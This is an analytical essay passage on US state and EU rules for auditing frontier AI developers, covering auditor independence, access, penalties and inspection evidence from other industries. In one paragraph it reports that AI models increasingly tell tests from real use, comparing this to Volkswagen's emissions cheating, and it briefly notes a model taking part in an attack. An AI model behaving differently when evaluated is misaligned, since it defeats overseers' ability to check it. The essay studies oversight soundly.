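The law firm Latham & Watkins describes SB 315 as the first US law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, which leaves the first auditors little history to examine.

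The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. Under the enacted text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee might not count, though shares in the developer surely would. The act also does not require developers to change auditors after some years or prohibit an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer. An auditor that hopes to keep the contract next year has a reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee cannot depend on the result.

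The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists as contractors.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These rules protect real secrets, but an auditor without copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding. The act grants access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviewing staff or running the model. A developer could argue that it must hand over the filter's test log but doesn't have to let the auditor test the filter.

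The Illinois act requires an audit of compliance with one of its sections, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor has to check them only if the developer's framework repeats them. Law firms describe the audit's scope in different terms. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster refers to its framework requirements.

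The audit checks whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, not whether its model is safe. In the invented case, the auditor would check whether the developer had the filter it promised, but not whether the filter was good enough or whether the developer should have promised more. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore pass easily. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit a move from transparency to verification, which is accurate if verification is understood to cover only the developer's promises.

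The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
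- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact the report on the same grounds as a transparency report.

The Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain full copies sometimes, because they exempted any unredacted report it holds from the public records law. A subpoena is the obvious way to get one. Until the state uses a subpoena, the audited company decides which passages the Attorney General may read, though the need for each redaction can be disputed later.

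The act's usual penalty caps apply to a developer that skips its audit. The missing report would be obvious, so p could be close to 100% if the Attorney General were willing to sue. Even then, a developer that cared only about money might skip a $1.5 million audit in the first year, when the most it could owe is $1 million. From the second year, the $3 million cap would make hiring an auditor cheaper. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although general fraud law still applies.

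### New York's lost audit and California's voluntary one

New York nearly had the first audit requirement. The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with redactions and send it to the state's homeland security division. The March 2026 amendment removed the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That objection could equally have justified making the audit requirement more precise.

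CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reported that California Governor Newsom had signed two bills on auditing, and both became law on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 creates a public designation for expert auditors, called "independent verification organizations". By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out the application process and the criteria, which must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company under assessment. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As in Illinois, the auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

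SB 813 does not require any developer to use an independent auditor. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit is expressly not a condition of developing or releasing a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary framework.

The bill's legal protection for developers who volunteered for certification or an audit shrank as it moved through the legislature. An early version gave the developer of a certified model a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim would have had to rebut. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

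A developer can therefore show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the victim can argue that the auditor looked at the wrong things. This limit is sensible while nobody knows how reliable such audits are, because a complete defence would have let a developer escape liability with one lenient report. But treating an audit only as evidence also gives developers less reason to pay for one, and it would not help the hypothetical developer in a state lawsuit over a broken promise that harmed nobody.

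The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains independence rules that are much more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not:

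- evaluate its own earlier work for the client;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit;
- let an individual seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law lets them do so immediately after finishing the report, which weakens the third rule considerably.

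The auditor must report any gaps in the access it received and keep the supporting documents for ten years, which is valuable to a state that may later need evidence. The report goes to the client, but the law does not require the client to publish it or send it to the Attorney General. The agency can investigate complaints about auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them for enforcement. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

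The two states' laws may overlap. An auditor who checks a developer's framework for Illinois will usually examine the same controls that the developer needs to comply with SB 53. An auditor based in San Francisco who does this work might therefore have to register in California from 2029 and then follow the stricter independence rules. The definition is unclear on this point, because "state law" probably means California law and the audit's stated purpose would be compliance with Illinois law.

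### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether a company should choose its own auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. The plants already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator.

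Half of the plants stayed under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true share was 59%. Many readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

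This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. The auditors in Gujarat also measured a physical quantity against a numerical limit. An AI safety judgement is harder to repeat, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a safeguard was "suitable".

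Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement that did most to tie the Gujarat auditors to their clients. The act bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but such a ban would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, because an auditor could still lose the next contract over an unfavorable result. Illinois could move to central payment fairly easily, since the act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. The agency could collect audit fees in the same way and appoint the auditors itself.

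Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models and some already do paid work for the developers. If four organisations were qualified and three had advised a particular developer, only one could audit that developer without a conflict of interest. The state could still choose the developer's auditor and have another team repeat a sample of the auditor's checks.

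Auditors can depend on a company for computing access as well as payment. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of computing access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI provided that access free of charge, and METR's investigators relied on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. An investigator who needs a company's models to search that company's records cannot easily continue if the company withdraws them, though this does not mean METR's findings were wrong.

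### Public authorities in New York and Brussels

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) is the first state office in the United States whose main task is to oversee frontier developers. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that in November 2026 DIGIT opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

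The law firm Davis Polk describes enforcement as split between DIGIT and the Attorney General. Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the original law, her office could have read the developers' unredacted safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version sends the reports to DIGIT instead. Her new unit will therefore depend on what DIGIT passes on.

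National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the department has set quarterly deadlines for developers' summaries of internal risk. A regular schedule makes it easy for the office to notice a missing summary, but does not help it judge whether a submitted summary is accurate.

A new centre at Binghamton University, started with $55 million in donations and capital, may help with that. It will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers does not mention any power for the centre to make a developer hand over an unreleased model or internal records. The centre could test products that anyone can buy. In the invented case, such tests would have exposed a weak filter but could not have proved that the filter was missing.

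The department has dealt with false declarations before. Since 2017 its cybersecurity rules have required banks, insurers and similar firms to certify their compliance every year. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, which sold insurance and investments, paid the department $3 million in a settlement. The company had certified compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The department also found two breaches that the company had not reported. That experience should help DIGIT, but the department can threaten an insurance seller's licence, and frontier developers don't need a licence.

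The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, and it has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office proceed in steps:

1. It can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
2. If that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
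3. It can require the developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to provide information or access up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the act's main duties. It can also judge more than whether a developer kept its own promises, because the act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk.

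The Commission has had these powers for only months, so it is not yet clear whether it will evaluate a large developer's model against the developer's wishes or restrict the model's sale. Using the powers also takes time, because the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation and may start with an informal dialogue before demanding anything. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions, but they make the powers less suited to a danger that lasts four weeks than to a long-lasting one.

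### What government inspections have achieved

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, has provided unusually good evidence on whether inspections change what companies do, because for years it randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that received a random inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for one but did not receive it.

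Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% more. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. Although the fines for most workplace violations are small, inspectors can evidently make companies safer without driving them out of business.

More inspections do not always help. Duflo and colleagues later ran another experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), in which the regulator greatly increased its visits to a random group of plants, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, and its staff had often found those plants already, so the extra visits rarely led to serious consequences. Californian employers may have responded better because inspectors pointed out hazards that were cheap to fix.

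A regulator of frontier AI could inspect every company instead of selecting some by lottery, but it could still choose at random which promise to check and when. If the invented developer knew that an inspector might ask for the filter's test log on any release day, it could not count on four weeks without a check. It would be hard to establish whether such checks made models safer, because AI catastrophes are much rarer than workplace injuries.

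Car safety is the closest American example of self-certification backed by a regulator. Carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some vehicles and can order a recall. It buys the test cars from dealers, so it does not need the carmaker's permission. The published standards specify how to run each test and what counts as a failure.

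The cost of a recall grows with the number of defective cars, so a recall deters a large manufacturer in a way that a fixed fine does not. The US auto safety regulator still misses serious problems. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. The regulator had received complaints and crash reports for years but had not connected them. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million for its delay, the most the law then allowed, and Congress later raised the limit to $105 million.

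A regulator could buy ordinary access to a released AI model and test it without warning. Models that a developer uses only internally would be harder to test. The regulator would also have to make sure that the model behaved normally during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution until it was over. The International AI Safety Report 2026 noted that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model may do this even if nobody at the developer intended it.

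The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on inspectors who depend on the company they inspect. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate parts of its certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This gives the agency access to expertise it could not afford to hire.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. The company later made the software more powerful, but the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed to leave the software out of the manuals. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf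 said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA had the legal power to examine the software and refuse certification, but it lacked the information and, in some areas, the expertise to see that it should. An Illinois auditor at least works for a separate firm, but the developer pays that firm and supplies the information it needs.

Boeing's experience also shows that a market ban can be far more expensive than a penalty. The criminal penalty in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department was $243.6 million. The FAA grounded the planes for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

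### Auditing without settled tests

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements and reports on a company's internal controls. An auditor can use them to check whether the responsible manager approved a release, whether the company ran the test named in its framework, and whether the log matches the transparency report. But accountants have no generally accepted test for whether a filter stops an expert from getting help with a biological weapon, or whether a model would deceive its developer.

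The California Chamber of Commerce's main objection to AB 1405 was that AI auditing lacked objective standards. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill premature for that reason and warned that a registry could encourage audits of doubtful quality. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses rely on.

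Incomplete standards for AI audits are mainly a problem when auditors must judge whether a model is safe, and financial auditing also began before its standards were complete. To check whether a promised filter was running on the day of release, an auditor needs access more than new scientific methods. A state could begin by auditing specific promises like this while researchers develop better tests for dangerous abilities.

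In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to make the differences between audits visible. The lowest is a review of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for the whole industry and the next level up as a near-term aim for the most advanced developers. The higher levels depend on methods that researchers have yet to develop.

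Readers could use a published level to judge how much confidence a clean report deserves. Under SB 315, an auditor who spent two weeks reading documents and one who spent six months testing models could both conclude that the developer had "substantially complied". Readers would notice the difference only if they read the required description of the method closely and knew what a thorough audit involves.

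Auditors also need oversight. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's staff found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The staff concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice. Illinois has no such inspectors for AI auditors, and California's agency will mainly investigate complaints.

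Regulators and auditors are both short of money and skilled staff. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge auditors for the cost. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee could keep out the small specialist groups that know most about dangerous models.

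### From an audit report to a lawsuit

A candid audit report saves an attorney general much of the investigative work, because it shows that the developer made a promise and broke it, and it identifies the records that prove this. In the hypothetical case, the engineer's documents raised the chance of a penalty from 20% to 54%, and a report describing the missing filter would help the state about as much.

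Let r be the probability that the auditor finds and reports the missing filter. If the state otherwise has its original 20% chance, then

p = r × 0.54 + (1 − r) × 0.20.

The Gujarat results give a rough idea of how much r, the share of violators that auditors report, can vary. When the plants paid their auditors, the auditors reported at most 7 of every 59 violators, or about 12%. If better incentives led auditors to report 80% of the violators they had missed, r would rise to about 82%.

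| Auditor | r | p | Fine needed to offset $77 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | $385 million |
| As lenient as the plant-paid auditors in Gujarat | 12% | 24% | $320 million |
| Reports every second violation | 50% | 37% | $208 million |
| Misses 80% fewer violations than the lenient auditor | 82% | 48% | $161 million |

These examples are only illustrations, since polluting factories and AI laboratories differ in many ways. But they suggest that a law requiring an audit may achieve little if it does not change the auditor's incentives.

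Developers also have a reason to want a bland report, because prosecutors can use it. Under SB 315, a finding of a "material deviation" from the framework is close to an admission that the developer violated the act, and the developer has to send the report to the official who can sue. The developer's lawyers will examine every sentence of the draft and may argue that a four-week gap was not material. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year, and whom the client could sue over a mistaken accusation, may write only that there are opportunities to strengthen the release process.

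Developers can also have their own lawyers review a model's safeguards before the official audit and claim that the findings are confidential legal advice. The public never learns of the problems but still benefits if the company fixes them. However, the official report becomes less reliable if the company uses the review to decide which records to keep from the auditor.

Keeping audits secret would make auditors and developers more candid, but it would deprive outsiders of evidence they need. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy offers a compromise. The agency waives most of the punitive part of a fine if a company voluntarily looks for violations, discloses them within 21 days and corrects them promptly, but it can still recover what the company gained from the violations.

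Illinois would have to adapt that policy, because it does not cover violations that a company finds through checks the law already requires. But the principle suits frontier AI. A developer that reported an honest lapse would avoid the punitive fine, so its auditor could describe the lapse plainly. The hypothetical developer would still have to give up its $77 million, so it could not profit by breaking its promise and confessing afterwards. SB 315 does not guarantee a reduced penalty for disclosure.

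### The invented case before an auditor

Suppose the developer releases its model in March 2029 and adds the filter four weeks later. An auditor who arrives in September cannot prevent the early release, but the records from March should still exist. The test log would show when the filter started working, and the transparency report would show what the developer claimed. A competent auditor who asked for both would probably find the violation, because the framework, the release date and the filter's first successful test are easy to compare.

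The auditor might still conclude that the developer had "substantially complied", because the filter had worked for most of the year. If the auditor considered the four weeks a material deviation, however, the auditor would have to report them as one. The developer could redact details of the filter on grounds of public safety, but it would have trouble justifying redacting the dates, because they would not help anyone build a weapon.

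Publishing the report could lead to lawsuits in all three states. If each state sought $1 million for the broken promise and another $1 million for the false transparency report, the developer could owe $6 million. At p = 48%, its expected penalty would be about $2.9 million. The early release would still be worth $77 million, so the violation would remain profitable even though the audit would make it easier to prove.

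An inspector could reduce the developer's gain by acting while the filter was still missing. If a public authority checked the release and had the model withdrawn after one week, the gain would fall from $77 million to about $19 million. With an 86% chance of a penalty, the fine would then have to be about $22 million to offset the gain. For SB 53's $1 million penalty to be enough, the authority would in practice have to check the filter before the release.
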